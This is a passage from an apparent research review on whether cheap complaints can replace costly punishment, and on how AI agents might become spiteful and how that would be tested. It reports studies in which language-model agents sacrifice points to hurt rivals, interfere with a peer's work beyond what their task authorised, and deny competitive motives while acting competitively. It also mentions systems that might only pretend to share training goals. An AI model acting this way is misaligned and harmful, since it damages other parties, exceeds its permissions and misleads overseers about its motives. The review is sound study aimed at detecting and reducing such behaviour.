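The timing also supports this. Dickinson and Masclet estimate that virtual points raised earnings in the first four rounds, before the shortage of fines had affected contributions, and had no clear effect after that. Waiting helped mainly from the fifth round on. They also found that fines deterred free riding no less in the venting conditions. Free riders who were fined still contributed more afterwards, but fewer of them were fined.

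The study concludes that venting led to higher contributions and less punishment, but in its data, average contributions rose only in the groups that just waited.

Much of this is uncertain because the study had only 27 groups. When Dickinson and Masclet compared group averages over all ten rounds, only the drop in fines from the no-outlet condition to the virtual-points condition came close to significance (p = 0.06), and none of the differences in earnings did. Their regressions support a reduction in fines in the two conditions with emotion reports, but not in the condition with waiting alone.

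The groups with virtual points give the best evidence that people became less willing to fine. Contributions were lowest in these groups, so players had more free-riding to punish, but they still punished less. In the groups that only waited, contributions were higher, so part of the drop in fines may just reflect less free-riding.

It is much less clear that expressing an emotion had any effect. Every group that reported emotions also waited, so the fair comparison is with the groups that only waited. Average fines were about the same, at 1.23 points with the reports and 1.15 without. Players who reported emotions fined less often, but spent about 4.4 points when they did, compared with 3.0 after waiting alone. The virtual points did go with fewer real ones, but assigning them is more like drafting the decision than venting, since the player then has five minutes to reconsider.

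Earlier research on catharsis is just as mixed. Dickinson and Masclet cite experiments by Bushman and colleagues (1999), in which people who read messages favouring catharsis and then hit a punching bag became more aggressive than a control group. Bushman (2002) found that doing nothing seemed to reduce anger most. Bolle and colleagues (2014), however, found that venting reduced aggression in a game of personal revenge, although in that game, as in Xiao and Houser's, other players learned what the person had expressed.

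### Telling people to stay calm

A five-minute wait might work because people use it to think differently about the game, which an experimenter can also ask them to do directly. *Anger Management* (2017) tested this approach in an experiment at Tufts University, where 132 students played the public goods game with fines. In half the sessions, the experimenters told players to stay calm and adopt a neutral, analytical attitude. In the rest, they told players to respond naturally with whatever thoughts and emotions came up. They had already used a questionnaire to sort the students into more aggressive and less aggressive groups.

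The calming instruction cut fines by 0.43 points per player per round in the less aggressive groups, or 74 per cent of the average under the natural instruction. In the more aggressive groups, it cut them by 0.27 points, or 47 per cent, but this reduction was not statistically significant. Earnings were 7 to 8 per cent higher in both sets of groups, but those differences weren't significant either.

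Antisocial punishment, meaning punishment of people who had given at least as much as the punisher, is more relevant to spite. Under the natural instruction, it made up 34 per cent of all punishments by aggressive players and 19 per cent of those by the others. Under the calming instruction, the share was 27 per cent among aggressive players and unchanged among the others. The number of antisocial punishment points did not differ significantly between the instructions for either type. The evidence that the calming instruction works is therefore weakest for aggressive players, who most needed calming.

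There are two further reasons for caution. First, the comparison group was invited to respond naturally to other people's intentions, which may have encouraged people to act on their anger and could explain some of the difference. Second, the appendix to *Anger Management* gives averages for 36 more students, who played in groups that mixed the two types, and those given the calming instruction fined more. Aggressive players bought an average of 1.54 points under the calming instruction and 0.35 under the natural one, and earnings were also lower under the calming instruction. These averages come from only nine groups, but they are enough to doubt that the instruction works everywhere.

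### Does the offender have to hear it?

Philippsen and colleagues used programmed partners in the Prisoner's Dilemma to separate venting feelings from telling the partner about them. After each round, some participants reported how they felt and then decided whether to pay to punish their partner.

To analyse the results, Philippsen and colleagues had to allow for people who punish for no particular reason. They call this tendency the punishment bias, b, and estimate it from rounds in which both players cooperated. If exploitation triggers punishment with probability m, then the share of exploiters who get punished is:

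share punished = m + (1 − m) × b

Suppose people punish 10 per cent of partners after mutual cooperation and 55 per cent of partners who exploited them. Then m is (0.55 − 0.10) / 0.90, or 0.5. The same formula, with other probabilities in place of m, applies to participants who defected and then punished either a fellow defector (hypocritical punishment) or a cooperator (antisocial punishment).

The first experiment tested 203 people in a laboratory. Half of them used picture scales to rate how happy and how aroused they felt, and the software told them that their partner would see the ratings. Those who gave ratings punished exploitation less often than those who had no way to express themselves. The effect was small, and most of the punishment remained.

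The second experiment, online with 1,681 people, added a group whose reports stayed private. Participants chose one of seven emojis and either sent it to their partner or only saved it. As in the first experiment, sending the emoji reduced punishment of exploiters, by a small amount, but saving it did not. This counts against venting as the explanation, since both groups had expressed the same kind of feeling in the same way but differed in whether they thought the partner would see it.

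People who made private reports also cooperated less and had a higher punishment bias. By the formula above, a higher b with an unchanged m made them slightly more likely to punish any partner, whether or not that partner had exploited them. Both kinds of report also made defectors punish fellow defectors more. All these effects were small and took a very large sample to detect.

The message did not change antisocial punishment in either experiment. In the first, such punishment was rare, perhaps because the partners couldn't punish. In the second, the partners fined participants who had exploited them. Philippsen and colleagues expected these fines to provoke more antisocial punishment and so make any effect easier to find, but they still found none. So the message replaced a few penalties against people who had behaved badly, but none of the extra penalties that defectors aimed at cooperators.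 This is what one would expect if spiteful punishers want the target to lose money.

Neither experiment tested revenge between people who meet repeatedly. Participants had a new partner each round, so they could not retaliate against whoever had fined them.

### Open conversation

A disapproval score or an emoji conveys very little. In a chat window, people can also agree beforehand what everyone should contribute, and explain a fine afterwards. The large experiment by Alsobay and colleagues shows how much chat matters for groups that have fines. They ran 180 versions of the public goods game, each with and without fines, for a total of 360 conditions. Only some versions had a chat window.

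In the first wave of games, fines raised average contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of players' tokens, but groups earned less on average. Alsobay and colleagues measured earnings on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everybody contributes everything. Fines lowered average earnings from 0.71 to 0.63 overall. In some settings they lowered earnings from 0.78 to 0.44, and in others they raised them from 0.56 to 0.80.

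To find out when fines help and when they do harm, Alsobay and colleagues trained a statistical model on the first 160 versions of the game and used it to predict the effect of fines in 20 new ones. They then scrambled one feature at a time to see how much worse the predictions became. Scrambling whether players could chat increased the error by 60 per cent. Scrambling the next most important feature, whether players started with their tokens already in the shared pot, increased it by 18 per cent. Fines consistently did more good, or less harm, in groups that could chat.

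The games ran for 1 to 30 rounds, and fines were more beneficial in longer games only if the players could chat. The advantage was smaller when players could see each other's earnings. Disapproval points, by contrast, became less effective over ten rounds in Noussair and colleagues' experiment. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that groups that talk may settle on a rule early and then rarely need to enforce it, and that talking may reduce arbitrary and retaliatory fines, but they did not test either mechanism.

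Their result concerns how well fines work when people can talk. It doesn't show that people who talk impose fewer fines, because they modelled earnings as the outcome. It also doesn't show which part of the conversation helps, because promises, plans and complaints were all mixed together, and complaints may have been the least important.

People's intuitions about these games are unreliable. Alsobay and colleagues asked 53 academics and 500 other people to predict the results of the new ones. None of them was more accurate than the statistical model, and the academics did no better than the others.

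### Venting, shame and expected sanctions

Feelings play some part when people punish. In Dickinson and Masclet's groups, people reported some anger in 71 per cent of the cases where they then punished and in 29 per cent of the cases where they didn't. Anger predicted whether they would punish, but not how heavily. In Noussair and colleagues' facial data, disgust was a better predictor than anger, and players' expressions became more positive the more points they assigned, whether the points were fines or disapproval. So sending disapproval may well feel good. But to count as venting, it must also leave the person less inclined to fine, and Philippsen and colleagues found no such reduction when the report stayed private.

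This matters for AI agents because venting depends more on emotion than the other explanations do. It requires a state in the sender that builds up, drives punishment and subsides when expressed. Writing an angry log entry does not obviously reduce any such state in a language model, and the entry becomes part of the text from which the model chooses its next action. *Outraged AI* (2025), a study of language models that can pay to punish unfairness, concludes that they give emotion priority over cost. A report of outrage might therefore lead to more punishment.

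If people fine offenders to let them know they disapprove, as Philippsen and colleagues' results suggest, the sender needs a goal but not necessarily a feeling. An agent that wants to register an objection could do so with a message instead of a fine, but a message would not be enough for an agent that wants the target to lose something.

Shame would explain why disapproval raises contributions even when it doesn't reduce the receiver's earnings. Noussair and colleagues found that players' expressions became more negative the more disapproval points they received, while fines had no such effect. An AI agent without shame could still respond to disapproval if its training had made it likely to change its behaviour when criticised.

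Disapproval may also work as a warning. Masclet and colleagues point out that a player who sends disapproval points may be about to contribute less unless the target contributes more. Such a warning matters only to people who will meet again, whereas shame should also affect strangers, so the higher contributions in fixed groups favour the warning explanation. But shame could also explain that difference, because people may feel more ashamed in front of someone they will face in the next round. In Xiao and Houser's game, the pair had no next round, so the message could not serve as a warning. It reduced punishment but did not make proposers more generous.

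A warning can work without emotion on either side, but the receiver has to remember who objected and predict what they will do next, and the senders have to follow through often enough for that prediction to be right. If agents complain every round and then carry on as before, a receiver that learns from experience has no reason to respond.

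## How could an AI agent become spiteful, and how would one tell?

People can arrive at a laboratory experiment already wanting a rival to lose, but an AI agent would have to acquire that wish in training. Macé and colleagues describe four ways this could happen. They draw on theory and research on people, not experiments on AI systems, so each is a hypothesis about what training rewards.

### Four routes to spite

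Spite can work as a commitment device. Suppose a developer trains agents by having them bargain over computing time thousands of times, with a public record of past disputes. One agent wrecks every deal that gives it less than 60 of 100 hours, even though this leaves it with nothing. The others learn to offer it 60, so the first agent's score rises, and training strengthens whatever makes it wreck deals, which could be a desire to see stingy partners lose.

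This idea comes from indirect evolutionary game theory, in which agents pursue their own preferences as well as they can, while selection favours the preferences that bring the most success. Spite is especially likely to be favoured in games like Chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If one driver seems not to mind a crash as long as the other suffers too, the other usually swerves, but only if they know about this preference. Macé and colleagues cite models by Dekel and colleagues (2007) in which selection does not favour such preferences when nobody can observe them. A complaint that sacrifices little is a poor substitute for this kind of penalty, because an agent persuades others by being willing to accept a loss.

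Macé and colleagues also posted their piece on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI risk, where a commenter questioned whether this counts as spite. If spite serves as a commitment, it is a means to an end, but the definition requires the agent to want the harm for its own sake. A follow-up comment answered that selection acts on what the agent wants. Hunger, similarly, exists because eating keeps animals alive, but a hungry animal simply wants food. Another comment suggested that spite might start as a strategy and become a goal in its own right during training. Hidden penalties would distinguish the two, because an agent that only bluffs has no reason to accept a loss to impose one.

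Spite can also be a direct proxy for reward, meaning that harming others tends to raise the agent's score however they react. For example, if a developer keeps only the top scorer from each group of four agents, an agent that wants its rivals to lose will often survive.

Agents may also learn spite by imitation. A developer might train a purchasing agent on records of how human buyers handled disputes, including some who lost money by dropping a supplier over an insult. The training rewards the agent for making the same choices, and holding grudges is a simple way to match them. Language models have already been trained on many accounts of grudges by then. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that a model first learns to simulate many different characters, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the assistant. On that view, the model can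 still simulate vengeful characters, and later training could draw out some of their traits. Agents that learn spite from people might also learn to settle sometimes for a rude note instead of a penalty, so the human experiments are probably a better guide to these agents than to agents that learned spite from a scoring rule.

The remaining route to spite is a failure of generalisation, where training produces good behaviour in the situations it covers and spite elsewhere. Macé and colleagues' toy example uses grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until somebody defects and then punishes for ever. In the public goods game where everyone contributes 20 tokens and earns 32, one agent might fine a free rider five points once, while another, playing grim trigger, would fine it as heavily as possible in every remaining round. As long as everyone contributes, neither agent fines anybody and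 both earn 32, so training does not favour the milder one. If a software fault later blocks one contribution, the grim agent will spend the rest of the game destroying both players' earnings.

Learning agents sometimes try random actions, so some defections would occur in training, and a very costly punishment would then lower the punisher's own score. This correction should be weakest late in training, when the agents have almost stopped experimenting. An agent could also follow a harsh punishment rule without having a spiteful motive. Macé and colleagues suggest that training may produce such a motive because a desire to harm defectors may be simpler to learn than a calculation of how much punishment deters.

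Human vengeance may have a similar origin. Macé and colleagues cite a review by Jackson and colleagues (2019), which found that people match the severity of revenge to the offence more than to what would deter future offences, and that they take revenge on partners they will never meet again.

An agent might also become spiteful when training strengthens a related trait. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* treats a persona as a bundle of tendencies that occur together in the training text, so strengthening one may bring in others. It notes that models have sometimes turned malicious after training on something as harmless as unpopular aesthetic tastes. A LessWrong commenter cited Moshagen and colleagues (2018), who found that spitefulness in people correlates with psychopathy at 0.74 and with sadism at 0.59. Training an agent to be ruthless in negotiations might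 therefore also make it somewhat spiteful, though nobody in the LessWrong discussion offered a test of this.

### Scoring agents against their rivals

Rewarding agents by rank could make them spiteful. Suppose agent A has 30 tokens and agent B has 31, and A can spend 1 token to remove 3 from B, which leaves A with 29 and B with 28. If the developer copies only the top scorer into the next generation, this penalty gets A copied instead of B. It improves A's position relative to B by two tokens, twice as much as earning an extra token would. If the developer instead rewards each agent for its own tokens, the penalty only loses A a token.

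If a third agent, C, also has 30 tokens, A's penalty leaves A with 29, B with 28 and C with 30, so C wins without paying anything. With more rivals, harming one tends to help the others as much as it helps the agent that paid.

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld applies this reasoning to tournaments where researchers submit strategies for games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. A strategy might occasionally get the chance to take 100 points from its opponent, undetected and without losing any points itself. Prizes proportional to points don't reward doing this, but prizes for rank always do, and would even make it worth giving up a few points for the chance. With only two entrants, one's loss is the other's gain. In a large field, harming a random opponent brings little benefit, because that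 opponent is unlikely to be a close rival. But if only two entrants can realistically win and they recognise each other, their match is again zero-sum. Oesterheld guesses that the problem is small in simple Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, which offer few ways to hurt an opponent at little loss to oneself, and larger in richer games.

The proposed remedy is to split the entrants into two groups at random. Each strategy plays only against the other group, but the organisers rank it only within its own. Since no strategy plays against its ranking rivals, hurting an opponent no longer improves its own place. The results are noisier, because with 40 entrants each strategy faces about 20 opponents instead of 39. Outsiders can bring the incentive back by publishing a combined ranking that entrants care about.

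A developer could use the same split to select agents in training, but spite could still develop through the commitment route. An agent with a reputation for wrecking deals gets better offers, which raises its own score, so both the split and absolute scoring would reward it.

An agent can also get a relative goal from its instructions. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) gave language-model agents an objective under which a peer's success lowered their own reward. Some agents interfered with a peer's work in ways their task did not authorise when they were losing and the software allowed an action that would turn the peer's lead into their own. None of these conditions alone produced the behaviour. Such an agent is pursuing the goal it was given, so its conduct is harmful but not spiteful in Macé and colleagues' sense, and changing the goal should stop it.

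Competition can also spoil peer review. *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) studies language models competing in debates, and its measures of their behaviour include deliberately negative reviews of opponents. It found that a fair judge made competitive behaviour less frequent. Increasing the number of debaters from four to ten made no significant difference, although harming a random rival should benefit a debater less in a larger group. The models may have been reacting to the competitive setting more than calculating what an attack would gain them.

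### Changing the training

Most of Macé and colleagues' proposals address the routes by which an agent could become spiteful. Developers can score agents on absolute performance, reward them for benefiting others, and replace zero-sum games with other tasks that teach the same skills. They can also remove Chicken-like games from training. Where agents learn from people, developers can filter vengeful examples out of the data and tell demonstrators how to behave in disputes. To deal with the grim-trigger problem, they can search for situations that provoke conflict and penalise spiteful responses there, which exposes the hidden punishment while training can still correct it.

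These changes must not make the agent much less capable or stop it from punishing when punishment is useful. Their effects also may not last. Macé and colleagues are mainly concerned with systems that end up with goals their developers did not intend. If an AI's early habits become its final goals, removing spiteful habits early could help even in these systems. If training tends to produce the same goals regardless of early habits, developers would have to change what the training rewards, and even that might not work on a system that only pretends to share the training goal. Macé and colleagues are not confident that the approach will work, but they think some of the changes take little enough effort to be worth trying.

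Taylor describes experiments by Maxime Riché that address part of this uncertainty. Riché was training language models to act spitefully in scenarios based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, then checking whether the spite carried over to other settings. In another version, Riché trained the model to help a spiteful user and tested whether it remained spiteful once that user was gone.

### Is an agent without spite easier to exploit?

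Removing spite might weaken an agent in negotiations. Suppose two agents must divide 100 hours of computing time, and each gets only 40 if they fail to agree. An agent that cares only about its own hours will accept anything above 40. A spiteful agent that values an hour lost by the other as much as half an hour gained for itself will refuse anything below about 47. A partner who knows this has to offer about seven more hours. The agent would lose those hours if developers removed its spite, which matters if the agent shares human values and its competitors do not.

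Macé and colleagues reply that other agents will mostly fail to adjust, because they may not know what the agent wants or may already have committed to a course of action. In the example, a partner that doesn't know about the spite might offer 42 hours. The spiteful agent refuses and both end with 40, so it loses two hours through spite instead of gaining seven. They also expect reducing spite to matter most where alignment has failed, and there the agent that gets the worse deal is one that humans would not want to succeed. They judge reducing spite moderately more likely to do good than harm.

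The reply is in some tension with the commitment route, which assumes that other agents notice spite and give way to it. Both can be right if agents observe one another for thousands of rounds in training but meet strangers afterwards. The objection is stronger in a shared system with a stable membership and a public log, where partners would probably notice spite.

An agent can resist exploitation without wanting anyone to lose. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, so it punishes every defection but resumes cooperation as soon as the other player does. According to *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), LOLA, an algorithm that takes account of how other agents learn, can find tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. However, Taylor lists as an open question whether training a model to resist exploitation also makes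 it punitive, meaning inclined to punish far more than the offence warrants.

### Separating spite from deterrence

Spite and deterrence predict different patterns of fines. One test is to fit a straight line relating the penalty points each player received to the tokens that player contributed. If players who gave 5, 10 and 15 tokens received 6, 4 and 2 points, the slope is −0.4, as one would expect from deterrence. If they received 2, 4 and 6 points, the slope is +0.4, and the fines discourage contributing.

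A positive slope shows that the fines work against cooperation, but revenge, rivalry or misreading the list of contributions could each produce one. Teo, who used this test on language models, also calculated the slope for the first round alone. Nobody has received a fine by then, so revenge cannot explain a positive slope in that round. Harmful fines can also produce a slope near zero. An agent that fines everyone four points has a slope of exactly zero, and a group in which free riders and contributors fine each other may have one too. Reporting the average fine and calculating the slope separately for high and low contributors can help identify these cases.

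To look for revenge, Teo correlated the punishment points an agent received in one round with those it sent in the next. A positive correlation suggests retaliation, but it can also arise because some groups fine heavily throughout, or because the agents that attract fines also tend to send them. A correlation near zero is hard to interpret too, because Teo's prompts kept punishers anonymous, so agents that wanted to retaliate could not know whom to punish. In a better test, the experimenter would insert fines at random and name a sender, so that any extra punishment of that sender must be a response to the fine. That response could still be an attempt to deter the next fine rather than revenge.

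Changing the harm-to-cost ratio h/c, where each penalty point takes h tokens from a rival and costs the punisher c, shows how much an agent is willing to pay for a rival's loss. An agent that values each token the rival loses at w tokens of its own will fine whenever w × h is greater than c, or equivalently when h/c is greater than 1/w. If w is one half, it starts fining once the ratio passes 2 and then buys as many points as it can. An agent that only wants to deter has to take slightly more than 12 tokens to cancel a free rider's gain of 12, so it needs fewer points as each point does more damage.

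| Harm-to-cost ratio | Points to deter a gain of 12 | Points to take 15 tokens as payback | Points if a rival's loss is worth half as much as one's own gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | As many as possible |
| 6 | 3 | 2 or 3 | As many as possible |

The test can therefore distinguish deterrence from an open-ended taste for harm, but not from measured payback. The cooperators in Falk and colleagues' experiment took about eight tokens from defectors at either price, which would fit both deterrence and measured payback. The test also cannot distinguish a mild taste for harm from a wish for a bigger lead. An agent that values each extra token of lead at β tokens of its own starts fining when the ratio passes 1 + 1/β, which is always above 1. If β is 1, it behaves exactly like the agent in the last column. Only fines at a ratio of 1 or below rule out the wish for a lead,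 and deterrence could still explain those fines.

The most direct test ensures that the agents never meet again and hides the fine from its target, as Crockett and colleagues sometimes did. *Outraged AI* comes close to this design. An anonymous observer with 10 points sees how one player divided 30 points with another, and can pay between 0 and 9 points to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The game is played once and the observer has lost nothing, so neither future benefit nor revenge explains a penalty, though a wish to enforce fairness still could. The equal splits provide a check, because an agent with a general taste for harm would punish those too, at least when punishing costs nothing.

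Removing future rounds tests for spite only if the agent takes the change into account. Teo's models contributed no less when told in the prompt that the round was the last. An agent may also punish out of habit, by applying a rule that worked in repeated games. Or it may always carry out its threats because a reputation for doing so deters others in general. Macé and colleagues mention that such policies might be desirable in principle. All of these agents would fail the test, even if they did not want the harm for its own sake.

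Every test result has another possible explanation, so Taylor recommends checking the tests themselves. Researchers can see whether different measures of the same trait agree, whether they predict behaviour in new settings, and whether small changes of wording reverse the result. They can also look for false positives. It would be hard to describe an agent as anything but spiteful if it harmed contributors, did more harm when it had to sacrifice less to do so, and continued in secret and across many wordings of the test.

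### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, had eight language models choose among four pairs of scores for themselves and a rival model. In one version, three of the options were 5 points for the model and 7 for the rival, 4 and 2, and 1 and −1. A model that chooses 4 and 2 over 5 and 7 loses one point but lowers the rival's score by five, which turns a deficit of two into a lead of two. If it chooses 1 and −1 over 4 and 2, both lose three points and the lead stays at two. That choice works like a fine at a ratio of 1, taking one point from the rival for each point the model gives up, so wanting a bigger lead is no reason to make it. The fourth option was worse for both and also left a lead of two.

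Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose the option of 4 and 2 every time. Qwen-3-30B began cooperatively, but after an aggressive move by its rival it gave up four points to lower the rival's score, explaining that relative position mattered more. The option of 4 and 2 would have given it the same lead while giving up fewer points, so Qwen either was trying to make the rival lose or misjudged the options. In a different version, Llama 4 Maverick accepted losses to impose large penalties. These models are from 2025 or earlier. The prompts described a scored evaluation and told each model whether it was ahead or behind, so some of them may have treated beating the rival as the task.

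*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses a statistical method to estimate, from an agent's behaviour, how much weight it gives to others' welfare. A weight of 1 means the agent values others' welfare as much as its own, and −1 means it values harming others as much as helping itself. This could turn a long record of play into a single measure of spite. But the method assumes that an agent gives everyone the same weight, so it would misjudge an agent that is hostile only to those who have fined it.

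Asking the agent why it punished is much less reliable. The models in Ramamoorthy and colleagues' study mostly denied competitive motives when asked directly, and several then chose competitively. Models also seem less likely than people to mention malice in others. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) compared how people and a language model, Gemma 4 12B, explained the conduct of an employee who had learned of colleagues' misconduct. Between 8.5 and 16.3 per cent of the people's answers mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues, compared with at most 1 per cent of the model's. When the story gave the employee a grudge, the model's share rose to between 55 and 93 per cent.

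Wu and Shi also used probes, simple formulas that estimate from a model's internal activity how strongly it represents a motive. In a related story about a doctor who reports a colleague's fraud, the reading for intent to harm rose sharply when the text said the doctor wanted to hurt the colleague. A similar probe might detect hostility that an agent leaves out of its explanation. But Wu and Shi's probes measure how a model represents a character's motives, and an agent can represent malice in a story without acting out of malice itself.

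## Do language-model agents punish defectors, cooperators or those who punished them?

A complaint can only replace a fine that an agent would otherwise have imposed, so it matters how often language-model agents fine one another and whom they fine. Some small models fine the most generous players, a larger one fines free riders, and several hardly fine anybody. Researchers know least about revenge, because their experiments hide who imposed a fine and, in one case, apparently the fine itself.

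### Fines that did not raise contributions

Teo ran the four-player, ten-round game of Herrmann and colleagues with Qwen 2.5 models, which anyone can download. They range from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each group consisted of four copies of the same model. In one version of the game, the copies could only contribute. In the other, they could also buy points to fine each other, and each point took three times as much from its target as it cost the buyer.

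| Parameters (billions) | Final contribution, no fines | Final contribution, with fines | Slope, all rounds | Slope, first round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | 0.62 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | 0.54 | −0.54 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | 0.41 | 1.04 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.25 | −0.30 |

The slopes give the extra fining points received per extra token contributed, so a positive slope means that generous players received more fines.

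In the human experiments that Teo uses for comparison, the option to impose fines raised final-round contributions from 3.0 tokens to 15.2. It lowered contributions among Qwen models of every size, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

These agents had less to gain from fines than people do. People who can't fine one another usually contribute less as the game goes on (0.91 tokens less each round in Teo's comparison data), and fines help mainly by preventing that decline. The Qwen models' contributions mostly stayed flat or rose without fines. This explains why fines brought no gain, but not why they caused a loss. The largest model also had plenty of room to improve, since it ended at only 8 tokens out of 20.

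### Who received the fines

With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a player who contributed ten tokens more than another received about six more fining points and lost about 19 more tokens to fines. These fines increased a player's net loss from contributing a token from 0.6 tokens to about 2.5.

The 32-billion-parameter model fined low contributors instead. Each extra token contributed saved a player 0.75 tokens in fines, slightly more than the 0.6 the player lost by contributing it. The fines therefore made contributing worthwhile on average, but contributions were no higher than without them. The agents may have settled on an amount at the start and kept to it, which is how Teo describes these models in general.

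The slopes show no clear trend with model size. They are positive at 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, close to zero at 0.5 and 3 billion, and negative at 32 billion. They also changed substantially when Teo reworded the prompt. Teo treats the targeting of contributors as a secondary finding that needs replication.

Revenge can't explain the first-round slopes of 1.41 and 1.04, because no agent had been punished yet. Teo concludes that the models that punish contributors do so by reflex from the start. The 7-billion-parameter model doesn't fit this account, because it fined low contributors in the first round and turned to high contributors only later. First-round slopes may also be unreliable, because copies of one model tend to contribute similar amounts, and the slope then depends on small differences.

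Rivalry doesn't explain the punishment of cooperators well either. Free riders keep the most tokens, so an agent trying to overtake other players would have more reason to punish free riders than cooperators.

Another possibility is that a small model simply matches large numbers with large numbers. The prompt lists three contributions, then asks for three numbers. A model that barely follows the rules might give the highest number to the highest contributor, or treat the points as a reward. An experimenter could check by changing the prompt so that each point gives the target three tokens. If the model still gave the most points to the highest contributor, it would not be choosing its targets to harm them.

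### The same fine under four names

Teo also described the same sanction to the models in four ways, as a deduction, a fee, points or a punishment. The table shows average contributions in the final round.

| Parameters (billions) | No fines | "Deduction" | "Fee" | "Points" | "Punishment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | 9.78 | 9.34 | 11.08 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | 16.03 | 13.07 | 12.57 |
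| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | 7.73 | 5.92 | 10.70 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | 5.49 | 5.87 | 7.98 |

Of the four names for the sanction, "punishment" went with the lowest contributions at 7 billion parameters but the highest at the other three model sizes. This is not the pattern we would expect if harsh language put agents off contributing. Teo infers that the sanction lowers contributions because of its economic cost, not its name.

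That is only partly convincing, because the cost was the same under all four names. At 14 billion parameters, final contributions still ranged from 5.92 to 10.70 tokens, a gap more than twice the 2.2 tokens by which the "deduction" version lowered contributions. So the name seemed to matter, though not in the way its harshness would suggest.

Other models are also sensitive to such details. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve downloadable models in several games. In one unusually extreme case, from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, swapping the order in which the prompt listed the two actions cut a model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Presenting the same information differently altered behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changing the content or set-up, for example by describing the actions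 in moral terms, altered it in 56 of 111.

The description of a complaint channel could change how agents fine each other even if they never complain, which complicates any test of cheap signals. A fair comparison would give the agents without a complaint channel some other channel, with a description of similar length but an irrelevant purpose.

### Choosing a group that can punish

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model choose, in each of 15 rounds, between a group whose members could punish and reward one another and a group whose members could not. Each agent had 20 tokens to keep or contribute to its group's pot, which the software multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the members. It had another 20 tokens, which it could spend on punishments and rewards if it had joined the group that allowed them. Each token spent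 on punishment took three tokens from another member, and each token spent on reward gave another member one. An agent earned 52 tokens a round if everybody contributed fully and 40 if nobody contributed.

| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (an earlier experiment) | 18.3 | 92.9% | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
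| GPT-4o-mini | 14.88 | 58.9% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.34 | 98.5% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.57 | 70.5% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.07 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.28 | 42.9% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.24 | 47.6% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

The o1 and o3-mini reasoning models, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem at length before answering, contributed less than the other models. Most models played five games, but o1-preview and the high-reasoning version of o3-mini played only one each.

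Every model gave more rewards than punishments, while people did the opposite. An agent that cares about the group's total has good reason to prefer rewards, because a reward only moves a token from one agent to another, while a punishment destroys four. The agents also had few free riders to punish. None of the four models without special reasoning training free-rode, defined as contributing 5 tokens or fewer. o1-mini did so 69 per cent of the time, but it usually chose the group without sanctions, where nobody could punish it. The experiment can't show whether rewards replaced punishments, because agents that could punish could always also reward.

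Agents can also punish heavily even when the ratio is low. GPT-4o-mini's contributions should have earned each agent about 48.9 tokens a round (40, plus 0.6 for every token contributed), but each earned only 41.4. Since rewards cancel out across the group, punishment probably destroyed the missing 7.5 tokens, or nearly two punishment tokens per agent per round. There were no free riders to punish, and 83 per cent of contributions were 15 tokens or more. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues don't report whom the agents punished, so some of these penalties may have been antisocial, and others may have pressed moderate contributors to give more.

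The study also included runs with a harm-to-cost ratio of 1, at which Falk and colleagues' defectors stopped punishing. It reports contributions but not penalties for those runs, so we can't tell whether the agents also stopped punishing.

### Revenge

In Teo's experiment, the fining points an agent received in one round were almost uncorrelated with those it sent in the next (−0.13 to +0.12). Teo takes this to suggest that the agents did not retaliate, but the fines were anonymous, so agents could not have targeted whoever had fined them.

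The agents may not have been told about the fines they received. Teo's appendix reproduces the prompts, and the one for assigning fines contains only the current round's contributions, with no history and no mention of points received. The prompt for contributing does list past earnings, but in the printed example these come from the pot alone, with no fines deducted. Unless the software passed on the information in some other way, the correlations would have been near zero even for a model strongly inclined to retaliate.

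Missing answers weaken the result further. When the software could not find numbers in a model's reply, it recorded a fine of zero. Teo points out that the true amount of fining was therefore at least as high as recorded, but expects little effect on the slopes and correlations. But if the failures were random, they would shrink both. For example, if a fifth of the answers were missing, a true slope of 0.5 would be measured as 0.4.

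Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues told each agent how much punishment it had received but reshuffled the identification numbers every round, so an agent could take revenge only on the group as a whole. One o1-mini agent contributed 10 of its 20 tokens in the first round and ended up about 11 tokens down, which it blamed on punishment from other members. It then moved to the group without sanctions and contributed nothing, a choice it was still defending in the sixth round.

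Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the agents' stated reasons into 15 categories. Among the models whose groups became more cooperative, 31 per cent of the explanations for punishments and rewards mentioned avoiding retaliation or punishment. The scheme had no category for revenge or spite, only a broad one for emotions such as frustration and distrust, so it could easily have missed those motives.

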